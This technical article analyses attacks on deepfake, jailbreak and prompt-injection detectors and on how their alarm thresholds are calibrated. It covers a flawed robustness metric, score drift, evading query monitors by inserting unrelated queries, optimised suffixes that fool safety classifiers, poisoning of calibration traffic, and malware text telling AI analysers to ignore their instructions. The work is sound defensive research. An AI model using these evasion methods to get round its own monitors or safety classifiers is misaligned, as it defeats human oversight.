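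Another team avoided the same problem. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) describes a detector called LaDeDa that, after training on FaceForensics++, had an AUC of 48.8 on Celeb-DF, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers did not attack it on Celeb-DF, because it had no useful performance there for an attack to reduce.

The study also gives one ASR for fakes and genuine images combined. If the detectors' errors on Celeb-DF were mainly false alarms, the ASR for fakes alone could be well below 53%.

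### A positive AMR while more attacks succeed

In C5, training on PGD raised the mean ASR from 53.0% to 58.4%. The paper reports an AMR of +10.3% for this result, although a rise in ASR should make the AMR negative.

Calculating an AMR for each attack or detector and then averaging them can reverse the sign of a result, for example, when a defence reduces one attack's ASR from 10% to 2% but raises another's from 60% to 80%. A reviewer might first guess that Serrano and colleagues averaged AMRs this way.

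| | ASR before | ASR after | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 2% | +80% |
| Attack B | 60% | 80% | −33% |
| Average of each column | 35% | 41% | +23% |
| AMR from the average ASRs | 35% | 41% | −17% |

The average AMR is +23% even though more attacks now succeed. Attack A dominates the average because the AMR magnifies changes in a low ASR. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces several well-known statistical puzzles to the difference between an overall ratio and an average of ratios. More data may not help, since *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011) shows, in work on ion counts in mass spectrometry, that the bias of an average of ratios doesn't shrink as the number of measurements grows. Marchiori and colleagues limited the effect of extreme values by counting any AMR below −100% as −100%.

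Averaging doesn't account for the numbers in this study, although it is a common cause of such contradictions. The appendix gives the ASR of each attack in C1 after training, which lets a reader calculate each attack's AMR. These AMRs average 74% for PGD training and 66% for FGSM training, whereas the published AMRs are 79.7% and 56.1%.

A simpler explanation fits much better. The published AMR seems to compare the ASR of one attack before training with the mean ASR of all three attacks afterwards. PGD alone had an ASR of 65.1% in C5, and after PGD training the three attacks averaged 58.4%, so

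(65.1 − 58.4) / 65.1 = +10.3%

This formula reproduces, to within rounding, all 24 AMRs published for the six single-attack training strategies across the four cases. The paper's text contains the same mix when it reports that PGD training reduces the ASR in C1 from 99.6% to 20.2%, because the first figure is for PGD alone and the second is the average of three attacks. The formula is still an inference, since Serrano and colleagues don't describe the calculation, but 24 matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

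The next table compares the published AMRs with ones that use the mean of all three attacks both before and after training.

| Attacks used in training | C5, published | C5, corrected | C7, published | C7, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | +10.3% | −10.2% | +10.2% | −7.3% |
| PGD, several surrogates | +14.4% | −5.1% | +18.9% | +3.0% |
| FGSM | −36.6% | −24.7% | −34.1% | −18.3% |
| FGSM, several surrogates | −21.5% | −10.9% | −13.2% | +0.2% |
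| FPBA | −4.4% | +10.4% | −0.4% | +7.3% |
| FPBA, several surrogates | −8.8% | +6.6% | +5.1% | +12.4% |

Seven of the twelve AMRs change sign. PGD was the strongest attack before training, so the mixed calculation gave PGD training too high a starting point and made it look helpful. FPBA was the weakest across datasets when the architectures matched, and close to the weakest when they didn't, so the calculation gave FPBA training too low a starting point and made it look harmful. A defender who chose by the published AMRs for C5 would train on PGD with several surrogates, which raised the mean ASR, and would reject FPBA training, which lowered it.

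The rows for training on all three attacks have a different problem. Their AMRs fit the mean ASR in C1 and C5, but not in C3 and C7. With several surrogates, for example, the published AMR in C7 is +2.0% although the mean ASR rose from 55.8% to 57.0%. The published averages aren't enough to explain the discrepancy.

### Does the training backfire across datasets?

Another experiment in the same paper avoids the mixed baseline. Serrano and colleagues trained each detector on two of the attacks and tested it on the third. The table lists those results next to the same attack's ASR before training.

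| Attack left out of training | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% → 29.7% | 89.8% → 39.5% | 65.1% → 68.1% | 66.7% → 72.9% |
| FGSM | 71.7% → 29.7% | 56.5% → 38.9% | 48.4% → 55.5% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
| FPBA | 85.8% → 35.7% | 59.9% → 39.9% | 45.5% → 64.1% | 51.5% → 66.2% |

Adversarial training helped in all six comparisons within FaceForensics++, even though the detectors had not been trained on the test attack. But the ASR rose in all six on Celeb-DF, with the largest rise, 18.6 points, for FPBA in C5. These increases support the paper's warning that adversarial training can backfire on unfamiliar images, and are better evidence for it than the published AMRs.

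The share of attacked images that the detectors got wrong rose, for at least two possible reasons. The detectors may have become easier to attack because they overfit to the traces of the training attacks, as Serrano and colleagues suggest. Or the training may have shifted the scores, so that more Celeb-DF images, attacked or not, fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The second possibility deserves attention because the paper measures performance on unaltered Celeb-DF images only by AUC, which rose from 79.8 to between 81.7 and 82.9, depending on the strategy. A detector can rank images better, which raises its AUC, and still make more mistakes at a fixed threshold.

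*RAID* deals with this by using only measures that don't depend on a threshold, because its researchers had not calibrated a threshold for their data. Its ASR is the relative fall in AUC under attack, so its ASR figures can't be compared with the rates above. If the hardened detectors' AUC on attacked Celeb-DF images had also fallen, a shift in scores couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Familiar attacks from familiar surrogates

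Hardened detectors are probably less robust than their best results within FaceForensics++ suggest. The test attacks were all made using the five undefended detectors, and the attacked training images apparently were too. A hardened detector has therefore been trained on the same attack, prepared on the same surrogate, though with other photographs. After PGD training, PGD succeeded about 0.1% of the time in C1, but FGSM and FPBA still succeeded about 30% of the time.

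The gain from training on all three attacks also depends heavily on having seen the test attack. In C1, the mean ASR is 1.1% when all three attacks are in the training data and 31.7% when the test attack is left out each time. The difference is 19 points in C3 but only about 4 points in C5 and C7. The paper instead compares FPBA's 64.1% in C5, when FPBA is left out, with 59.1% for the full mixture. This is less useful because the second figure again averages three attacks.

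The same problem affects the surrogates. In C3, training on PGD examples from several architectures reduced the mean ASR to 14.4%, compared with 34.2% with examples from only one. Serrano and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of diversity. But a real attacker's surrogate wouldn't be among the models the defender used for training, and they never tested on a surrogate held out of training.

On Celeb-DF, the evidence that diversity helps is mixed. Using several surrogates lowered the mean ASR in five of the six single-attack comparisons. Using all three attacks did not help, since FPBA alone gave a lower ASR than the full mixture in both C5 and C7.

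The averages also hide large differences between detectors. After FGSM training, PGD succeeded 7.9% of the time against SRM and 72.0% of the time against RECCE in C1. With only five detectors, replacing one could change an average by several points. Serrano and colleagues report no repeated training runs or confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell whether small differences, such as the 2 points between two versions of FPBA training in C5, are due to chance.

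### Which conclusions survive

The finding that attacks transfer between architectures within a dataset is well supported. PGD's 89.8% rate in C3 and the rates near 60% for the other two attacks are all far above any plausible clean error on FaceForensics++. The finding applies to an attacker who has the defender's training data.

Adversarial training also clearly helps within a dataset, including against an attack that the detector hasn't seen. The study includes no adaptive attacks, so this holds only for fixed ones.

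The finding that protection is weak across datasets also holds without the AMRs. The best strategy lowered the mean ASR by 5.5 points in C5 and 6.9 points in C7, while every strategy in the table lowered it by at least 50 points in C1 and 24 in C3. The problem in C5 could affect the size of these differences, but C7 shows the same pattern and doesn't depend on the target's own gradients.

The results support only the claim that the detectors misclassify about half of the attacked images, not the stronger claim that attacks succeed half the time across datasets. The claim that attackers don't need the defender's data remains untested, and the ranking of training strategies by AMR should be discarded.

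### What to rerun

Serrano and colleagues could resolve much of the remaining doubt without new training. If they kept the detectors' scores from the 1,920 evaluations, they could calculate the clean error, the conditioned ASR for fakes alone, and the AUC on each attacked set. They could also publish the AMR for each attack against each detector, with the same attack before and after. These results would show how much of the damage on Celeb-DF comes from the attacks and how much from ordinary errors or a shifted threshold.

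A noise control is nearly as easy to run. *RAID* compared its attacks with random noise of the same maximum size and found that the noise reduced the AUC by 10 to 16%, while the attacks reduced it by 65 to 87%. The same comparison on Celeb-DF, with noise of 9/255, would show how much more the attacks achieve there than random noise does.

Testing an attacker without the defender's data requires new surrogates. The researchers would train the five architectures on Celeb-DF and use them to attack the existing targets with the same images. They should also train a second copy of each FaceForensics++ detector from a new random start, so that C1 and C5 have separately trained surrogates. The cases would then separate two things that the study combines.

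| Surrogate trained on | Images under attack | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | FaceForensics++ | Starting point: both parties and the images match |
| FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | The effect of unfamiliar images |
| Celeb-DF | FaceForensics++ | The effect of the attacker having other data |
| Celeb-DF | Celeb-DF | Both effects together |

Adding ten new surrogates to the original five would make 15. With three attacks and two sets of images, they would produce 90 attacked sets, to be tested alongside the two unaltered ones. Testing all 60 existing models on these 92 sets would take 5,520 evaluations, almost three times as many as in the study, but only the ten new models would need training. Celeb-DF contains one type of fake and FaceForensics++ contains four, so the new surrogates would differ from the targets in both the source and the variety of the fakes they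 were trained on. A third dataset with several types of fake would help separate those two differences.

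## Setting the alarm threshold when ordinary traffic changes

The hardened detectors in the Thales benchmark may have made more mistakes on Celeb-DF partly because their thresholds no longer suited the images. This can happen without an attacker, when the defender sets the threshold on one collection of harmless inputs and ordinary users then send something different. The false-positive rate changes even though the detector is the same. Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis can cause this, and so can a new phone camera at the identity-check service.

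### From a budget to a threshold

The defender starts with a false-positive budget α, the share of harmless inputs it is willing to flag. It scores harmless inputs that the detector did not train on and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 harmless sessions, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten sessions above it. The evaluator uses harmful inputs only afterward, to measure how many exceed the threshold.

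The size of the collection limits how accurate the threshold can be. For a threshold set this way on 1,000 sessions, the actual false-positive rate will be between about 0.6% and 1.7% nine times out of ten, whatever the detector. With 200 sessions and two scores above the threshold, the range is about 0.4% to 3.1%. These ranges assume future sessions come from the same distribution as the collected ones.

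Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same distribution with mean 3. Allowing false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic puts the threshold at 2.33. Then an app update changes the video compression and moves every score by 0.8.

| Change in scores | AUC | False-positive rate | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
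| All rise by 0.8 | 0.983 | 6.4% | 93% |
| All fall by 0.8 | 0.983 | 0.09% | 45% |

The AUC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. Customers complain when scores rise, but a fall is harder to notice because the operator sees fewer alarms while more fakes get through. If only the harmless scores rise, the AUC drops to 0.94, which still looks good, and the false-positive rate is again 6.4%.

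*SpecGuard* (2026) shows a similar pattern in real data. Its detector identifies backdoors, hidden behaviours in a language model that a secret trigger switches on, by measuring how often the model accepts proposed next words. The acceptance rate on clean inputs was lower and more variable for news summaries than for structured tasks such as code. Triggered inputs still had a much lower average rate than clean inputs of every kind, and the AUC on the summaries was 0.874. *SpecGuard* recommends keeping the detector and setting its threshold on representative traffic from the deployment.

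### A 5% budget on real users' prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well thresholds carry over for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors tested read a language model's internal activity. MTK compares a prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples at each layer of the model, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect examines the model's hidden states, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those states. A fifth method, windowed perplexity, measures only how improbable the prompt's wording is.

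The curated harmless data were 200 prompts from Dolly. The deployment-like data came from ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain prompts real users sent to chatbots. The table shows the share of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged when its threshold was set on the Dolly prompts for a 5% false-positive rate. The columns are the four chat models whose activity the detectors read.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
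|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the budget.

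Tehabsim and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the false alarms. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little, so the false alarms weren't mostly mislabelled attacks. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold, so sample size wasn't the cause. Thresholds transferred better between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either.

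For MTK and the linear probe, part of the problem is that the detectors' own harmless examples included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. A defender who calibrates on held-out examples from the training source makes the same mistake, and testing on more examples from that source won't reveal it. Leave-one-dataset-out testing can reveal it if the evaluator keeps the threshold fixed.

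### What the corrected threshold catches

Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat lowered its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but also reduced detection. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. Much of the higher detection rate came from using a threshold that also flagged almost a quarter of ordinary users.

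The average hides large differences between families. The table gives MTK's results for five of them with the ToxicChat threshold.

| Attack family | Llama-2: AUC | Llama-2: caught | Mistral: AUC | Mistral: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template with an optimised suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (translated request) | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
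| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR (rewritten by another language model) | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |

A detector can have an AUC of 0.942 and still catch only 11.4% of SAA prompts if their scores are clustered near the threshold. Suppose all the SAA prompts had the same score, and 5.8% of harmless prompts scored higher. The AUC would be 0.942, but the detector would catch none of the SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5% and all of them at 6%. The real data come close to this. On Llama-2, SAA detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A result this sensitive could change with the next calibration sample, so an evaluator should plot detection against the false-positive rate around the chosen threshold.

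Other missed attacks score far below the threshold. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads) at a 1% false-positive rate on one dataset, then kept them fixed on others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and dataset. Wherever there were enough missed attacks to measure, the detectors gave them an average attack probability of 0.01 or less. Lowering the threshold slightly won't catch attacks like these unless it is already close to zero.

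With a stricter budget of 1%, none of the four internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The budget can also change which detector is best. On Llama-3, MTK had a higher average AUC than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938) and caught more attacks at 5% (74.2% against 68.3%). At 1%, however, the probe caught 41.6% and MTK caught 17.4%. Windowed perplexity had an average AUC of 0.595 on Llama-3 but caught every SAA prompt at both budgets, so it could complement either of them.

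MTK's results also depend on its stored examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA attacks and recalculated the threshold. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell, and detection of the other families dropped from 47.2% to 9.5%. After adding examples of a new attack, evaluators therefore need to recalculate the threshold and retest the detector on every old attack.

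All these detection rates are for published jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against the detectors. They don't measure performance against adaptive attackers, who would probably get more through. Tehabsim and colleagues also count flagged prompts rather than harmful answers prevented, and some of the prompts might have failed against the chatbot anyway.

### How rare attacks affect the alarms

A budget of 5% may sound strict, but almost all traffic is harmless. If π is the base rate, the share of inputs that are harmful, then

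share of alarms that are true = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Suppose the identity-check service receives 100,000 sessions a month, one in 1,000 is a fake, and the detector catches 90% of the fakes. The last row uses MTK's 23.6% from the first table of jailbreak results.

| False-positive rate | Fakes caught | Honest customers flagged | Alarms that are true |
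|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 23.6% | 90 | 23,576 | 0.4% |

A test set with equal numbers of real and fake faces would hide this. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about 95% of the detector's alarms on that set would be correct.

A queue in which 8% of alarms are true can still be worth a human reviewer's time, because fakes are about 80 times as common there as in the full traffic. Automatic rejection would be much harder to justify, because it would turn away eleven honest customers for every fake. The company can base the budget on its reviewers' capacity. If they can examine 1,000 sessions a month, the budget can't be much above 1%.

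A stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. The linear probe on Llama-3 flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts with the 1% budget and 3.0% with the 5% budget. At the same base rate and volume, and with the twelve attack families equally common, it would catch about 42 of 100 attacks with 400 false alarms under the 1% budget, and 68 with 3,000 under the 5% budget. Moving to the larger budget would add almost 100 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

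In the identity-check example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be true. At that rate, only about nine of 10,000 honest sessions would score above the threshold, so an evaluator with a few hundred harmless test inputs can't check whether a detector's false-positive rate is that low.

### Monitoring the scores for drift

Operators rarely learn quickly which inputs were harmful, so they can't watch the error rates directly. They can watch the scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. It stores a reference set of scores from normal operation and compares it with a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

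D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3.

The monitor needs its own alarm threshold because it checks repeatedly over overlapping windows, and a threshold from the ordinary one-off test would raise too many false alarms. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

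In one test, 500 harmless prompts were followed by real jailbreak prompts from public collections. The monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, after an average of 32.6 prompts. It succeeded in all ten runs with the classifier Llama Guard and in seven of ten with DeBERTa. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 64% to 95%.

This was an abrupt change from harmless prompts to jailbreaks. In a simulation that mixed the two kinds of score, the same monitor needed at least 20% of scores to be shifted to reach 80% detection. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations, detected a 4% share of shifted scores after about 930 inputs. If fakes at the identity-check service became ten times as common, they would still be only 1% of sessions. A score monitor is therefore better suited to detecting changes in ordinary traffic, or a very large attack, than to detecting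 individual fraudsters.

The mismatch that the monitor is meant to detect can also make it fail. Leong calibrated it on fairly uniform harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The share of harmless streams that raised an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%. Real traffic might be less mild than this mixture, because Leong had removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. CUSUM's behaviour on mixed traffic is unclear, because it raised alarms on every stream in one run and its alarm rate hardly changed in another.

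### Successful attacks look like safe traffic

Leong also tested 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa misclassify them. DeBERTa's own monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs because, with their suffixes intact, the prompts scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe ones. A monitor that uses only the detector's scores can't distinguish a successful evasion from harmless traffic.

Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with its normal average of 0.05, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All 40 runs used the same 22 prompts, and shortening the texts had cut the suffix off four of the prompts, so these counts illustrate the problem but don't give a reliable detection rate.

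A second classifier can help if the defender compares the two scores for each input. In a larger test, 49 attacked prompts got past DeBERTa. Leong set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the disagreement between classifiers on clean inputs. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard raised an alarm on 37 of the 49 prompts, and comparing it with Text-Moderation raised one on 46. This threshold also flags about 5% of clean inputs, so false alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, and the alarms need further review.

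The second classifier offers less protection once the attacker has a copy of it. In a test with two related DeBERTa models, Leong optimised the attack against both. Of 13 prompts that both models had first scored as unsafe, six scored below 0.5 on both after the attack.

### Recalibrating after an alarm

A drift alarm doesn't show whether honest users, attackers or both have changed. The identity-check company should sample recent sessions and have people check them before it changes the threshold. If harmless sessions now score differently, it can recompute the quantile from verified recent sessions. It should then measure the false-positive rate on other recent sessions and repeat the detection tests, because a corrected threshold may catch far fewer attacks, as the MTK results show.

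The verified sessions have to include customers whom the detector flagged and reviewers later cleared, in the proportion in which they occur. If the company uses only customers whom the detector accepted, the sample is missing the highest-scoring 1% of honest sessions. A new threshold set to flag 1% of that sample would flag about 2% of all honest sessions, and the next round would flag about 3%.

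Leong tried to adapt without new labels by using conformal prediction. This method gives each input a set of plausible labels, with a threshold chosen so that the true label should be in the set 90% of the time. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains. After a drift alarm, each old calibration example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

so that examples typical of the new traffic count more. A small classifier, trained to tell old inputs from new ones, estimates this ratio.

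For three of the four safety classifiers, the reweighting step stopped working without warning. The small classifier separated old from new inputs perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting. An operator can check for this by calculating (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal.

Reducing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 dimensions restored much of the benefit on jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts whose predicted set contained the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But all of Leong's calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a change in harmless traffic alone.

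### When the attacker shapes the calibration data

Many services would prefer to recalibrate automatically on unlabelled recent traffic, but attackers contribute to that traffic. Suppose the identity-check company sets its threshold so that 100 of the latest 10,000 sessions score above it. A fraudster can submit crude fakes with very high scores, expecting all of them to fail. These fakes take some of the 100 places that honest sessions would otherwise fill, so the threshold rises. The table shows the estimated effect on better fakes submitted later, based on the bell curves from the start of this section.

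| Crude fakes among 10,000 sessions | Honest sessions above the threshold | Later fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% |
| 50 | 50 | 66% |
| 80 | 20 | 55% |
| 95 | 5 | 39% |

At the normal base rate of one in 1,000, there would be about ten fakes, too few to have much effect. A fraudster could also flood the service with sessions that score very low, which would lower the threshold and cause false alarms for honest customers.

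One safeguard is to assume a limit on the manipulation and set the threshold for the worst case within that limit. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) assumes an attacker can alter at most k calibration points and uses the most conservative quantile consistent with that limit. The same idea works for a simple threshold. If the attacker has altered at most 50 of the 10,000 scores, the clean 100th-highest score must lie between the observed 50th and 150th. Choosing the 150th ensures the threshold isn't too high, but up to 200 of the clean sessions may then score above it, which would double the false-positive rate.

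A bound that prevents extra false alarms may let more attacks through, so the choice of bound depends on which harm matters more. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) likewise treats removing labels from a prediction set and adding labels to it as separate failures.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a method for controlling false alarms in this setting. The study's detectors flag inputs unlike those seen in training. When the threshold was set on training data with a false-positive budget (α) of 10%, they flagged 19.4% of normal inputs on average. Balachandran instead sets the threshold on recent unlabelled traffic so that at most α(1 − π̂) of all inputs raise an alarm, where π̂ is a cautious upper estimate of the contaminated share. This keeps the false-positive rate within α even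 if every alarm comes from a normal input, provided π̂ is at least the true share. A small extra margin covers sampling error.

The method kept the false-positive rate within 10% in all 1,695 tests with drift, averaging 4.2%. Its detection rate was typically about two-thirds that of a perfectly calibrated threshold. The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed attacks, so it wouldn't stop the fraudster with crude fakes.

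Balachandran also proves a limit for any method without labels. Traffic may contain more high-scoring inputs because normal inputs have changed, or because attackers have added inputs that look exactly like the highest-scoring normal ones. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases. A method that keeps false alarms within α in the first case can catch at most

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the attacks in the second. With α = 10% and π = 5%, the limit is 69%. With a 1% budget and the same contamination, it is 17%. This is a worst case, and attacks that don't resemble normal inputs are easier to catch, but it shows why checking even a small random sample of sessions is valuable.

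Some detectors use their own decisions to add recent inputs to their stored examples. In Balachandran's tests, normal inputs came to make up more than 90% of a collection meant for unusual ones, particularly when unusual inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. The detectors' AUC fell by 0.163 on average. Judging each new example against a fixed reserve collected before deployment, instead of against the growing collection, kept the share of wrongly stored examples at or below 11.1%. This guarantee holds even against an attacker who has seen the reserve, but only while normal inputs still resemble it, so the defender needs a new verified reserve after traffic changes.

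The evaluator can test the whole recalibration procedure before launch. For the identity check, the evaluator would add 0, 50 and 95 crude fakes to a copy of last month's traffic and run the procedure each time. After each run, they would measure the false-positive rate on verified sessions and the detection rate on a separate set of better fakes. Adding thousands of low-scoring sessions instead would test the opposite attack. If either rate changes too much, the company should require human approval before a new threshold takes effect.

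## Matching test cases to real deployments

A detector might have an ASR of 60% in C1 and 10% in C8, but the grid doesn't show which figure applies to a particular service. That depends on who can get the model, how often they can attack, and what the detector receives in normal use. Four questions about the deployment narrow down the cases. Their order matters because an early answer can make a later question almost irrelevant.

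### Four questions about a deployment

The evaluator should check whether the detector's weights, architecture or training data are public. If the weights are public, the attacker can attack the model itself, which is case C1. If only the training data are public, the attacker can match the dataset source (C1 to C4). If only the architecture is public, C5 and C6 are the likely cases. The evaluator should also check whether the developer started from a public pretrained network.

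Matching a test case to a deployment requires knowing whether outsiders can query the detector and whether they can see its scores. They may see more than the operator intended. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how security researchers noticed that the email security company Proofpoint was attaching its spam model's outputs to the headers of scanned emails. The researchers sent the service many emails, trained a surrogate on the outputs, and used it to design messages that evaded the filter.

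Whether an attack is profitable depends on the cost of each attempt as well as the success rate. Suppose a stolen identity costs $40 and an account opened with it is worth $500. The fraud is profitable if more than 8% of the identities get through. A defence that cuts the success rate from 30% to 10% would reduce the losses, but the fraud would still be profitable. Also raising the fraudster's cost to $60 per identity would increase the break-even rate to 12% and make the fraud unprofitable.

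Results on held-out data are a fair guide to how a detector will perform in deployment if the inputs there resemble the training data. Otherwise, the evaluator needs attacked versions of inputs from the deployment and a threshold set on recent traffic. The evaluator should also measure the attack success rate (ASR) at a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues regard a rate of 1% as closer to real use than 5%, because false alarms take up analysts' time.

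### Three kinds of detector

The table applies the questions to three typical systems. The answers are generalisations, and any one product may differ.

| | Open-weight detector | Paid detection service | Private in-house filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Weights and architecture, often the training data too | Usually little, though the supplier may name its datasets | Nothing official, but the filter may build on a public network |
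| Queries and scores | Unlimited, with scores, on the attacker's own copy | Available to anyone who pays, often with scores | Acceptance or rejection at most |
| Cost of an attempt | Almost nothing | A fee, and possibly a closed account | A stolen identity, a blocked sender or a traced connection |
| Source of inputs | Whatever each operator's users send | The mixed traffic of many clients | One organisation's own traffic |
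| Likely cases | C1, or C5 and C6 if the operator retrained it on private data | C7 and C8, or C3 and C4 if the supplier used public data | C7 and C8, or C5 and C6 if it builds on a popular network |
| Test to run first | Adaptive attack on the model itself | Attack with a realistic number of queries | Transfer attack with a few attempts, then a leak |

A detector that runs on customers' own machines belongs in the first column even if its maker never published it. Researchers reverse-engineered the anti-virus product Cylance, found the text that its whitelist used to identify harmless software, and added that text to malware, which the product then classified as harmless.

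The DUMB cases describe the paid service poorly because an attacker may start in C8 but can train a surrogate on the service's answers or keep submitting variants until one passes. Either method may help more than having the right dataset. The evaluator should therefore report the ASR for several query budgets, such as 0, 100 and 10,000, instead of the transfer result alone.

The operator can make such probing harder. Eykholt and colleagues attacked an image classifier 100 times each with PGD and Square, two methods that query the model repeatedly. Square needs only the model's outputs. Without monitoring, both methods always succeeded. The researchers then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. Against a hardened classifier with this monitor, PGD succeeded 7 times and Square 13 times. When the attacker inserted 35 unrelated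 pictures between attack steps, PGD succeeded 25 times and Square 23 times. With longer gaps, the attacks almost always succeeded. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts.

Monitoring does not help against an attack prepared entirely on a surrogate, because the operator sees only one submission. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is needed when the attacker already has a working input. Transfer tests therefore remain useful even for a service with good monitoring.

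The identity-check company bought its detector. If the supplier sells to anyone, the company should use the middle column, because the fraudster can buy the same product and test attacks on it. If the supplier vets its customers, the right-hand column is a closer match.

### How much access outsiders have in practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on typical access. Between April and July 2023, the researchers surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry about what outsiders could access in those systems. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion, where outsiders have the model and can submit inputs. 34.6% described a system where outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had the model.

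The next table compares the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

| Queries | Share of participants | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | n/a |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | n/a |
| No answer | 19.1% | n/a |

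Most published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few real systems set a query limit in that range. Access tends to be either very restricted or unrestricted. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, and they call for more studies of transfer between datasets as well as between models. The DUMB grid is meant to measure this kind of transfer.

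Two other results suggest that private systems are easier to imitate than their owners may think. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and shared pretraining made attacks transfer better in the 60-detector study. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 17% took at least half of it from public sources. An attacker can't download such a dataset but may be able to collect a similar one.

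The survey covers AI systems in general, and only 13.7% of participants worked for cybersecurity companies. Detectors probably accept outside inputs more often than the average AI system, since a spam filter, for example, has to process whatever strangers send. The answers are also self-reported and more than three years old. Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be higher, because participants could report only the routes they knew about.

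### Attackers who met deployed detectors

Recent reports show attackers targeting AI-based checks with simple methods. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample containing text that told any AI model analysing it to ignore its previous instructions. The company's summary, *AI Evasion*, calls it the first documented case of malware built to mislead AI-based security tools this way. The text failed against the language models the researchers tried, and the sample looked more like an experiment than a finished product. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first attempt it had observed to evade an AI system that reviews advertisements.

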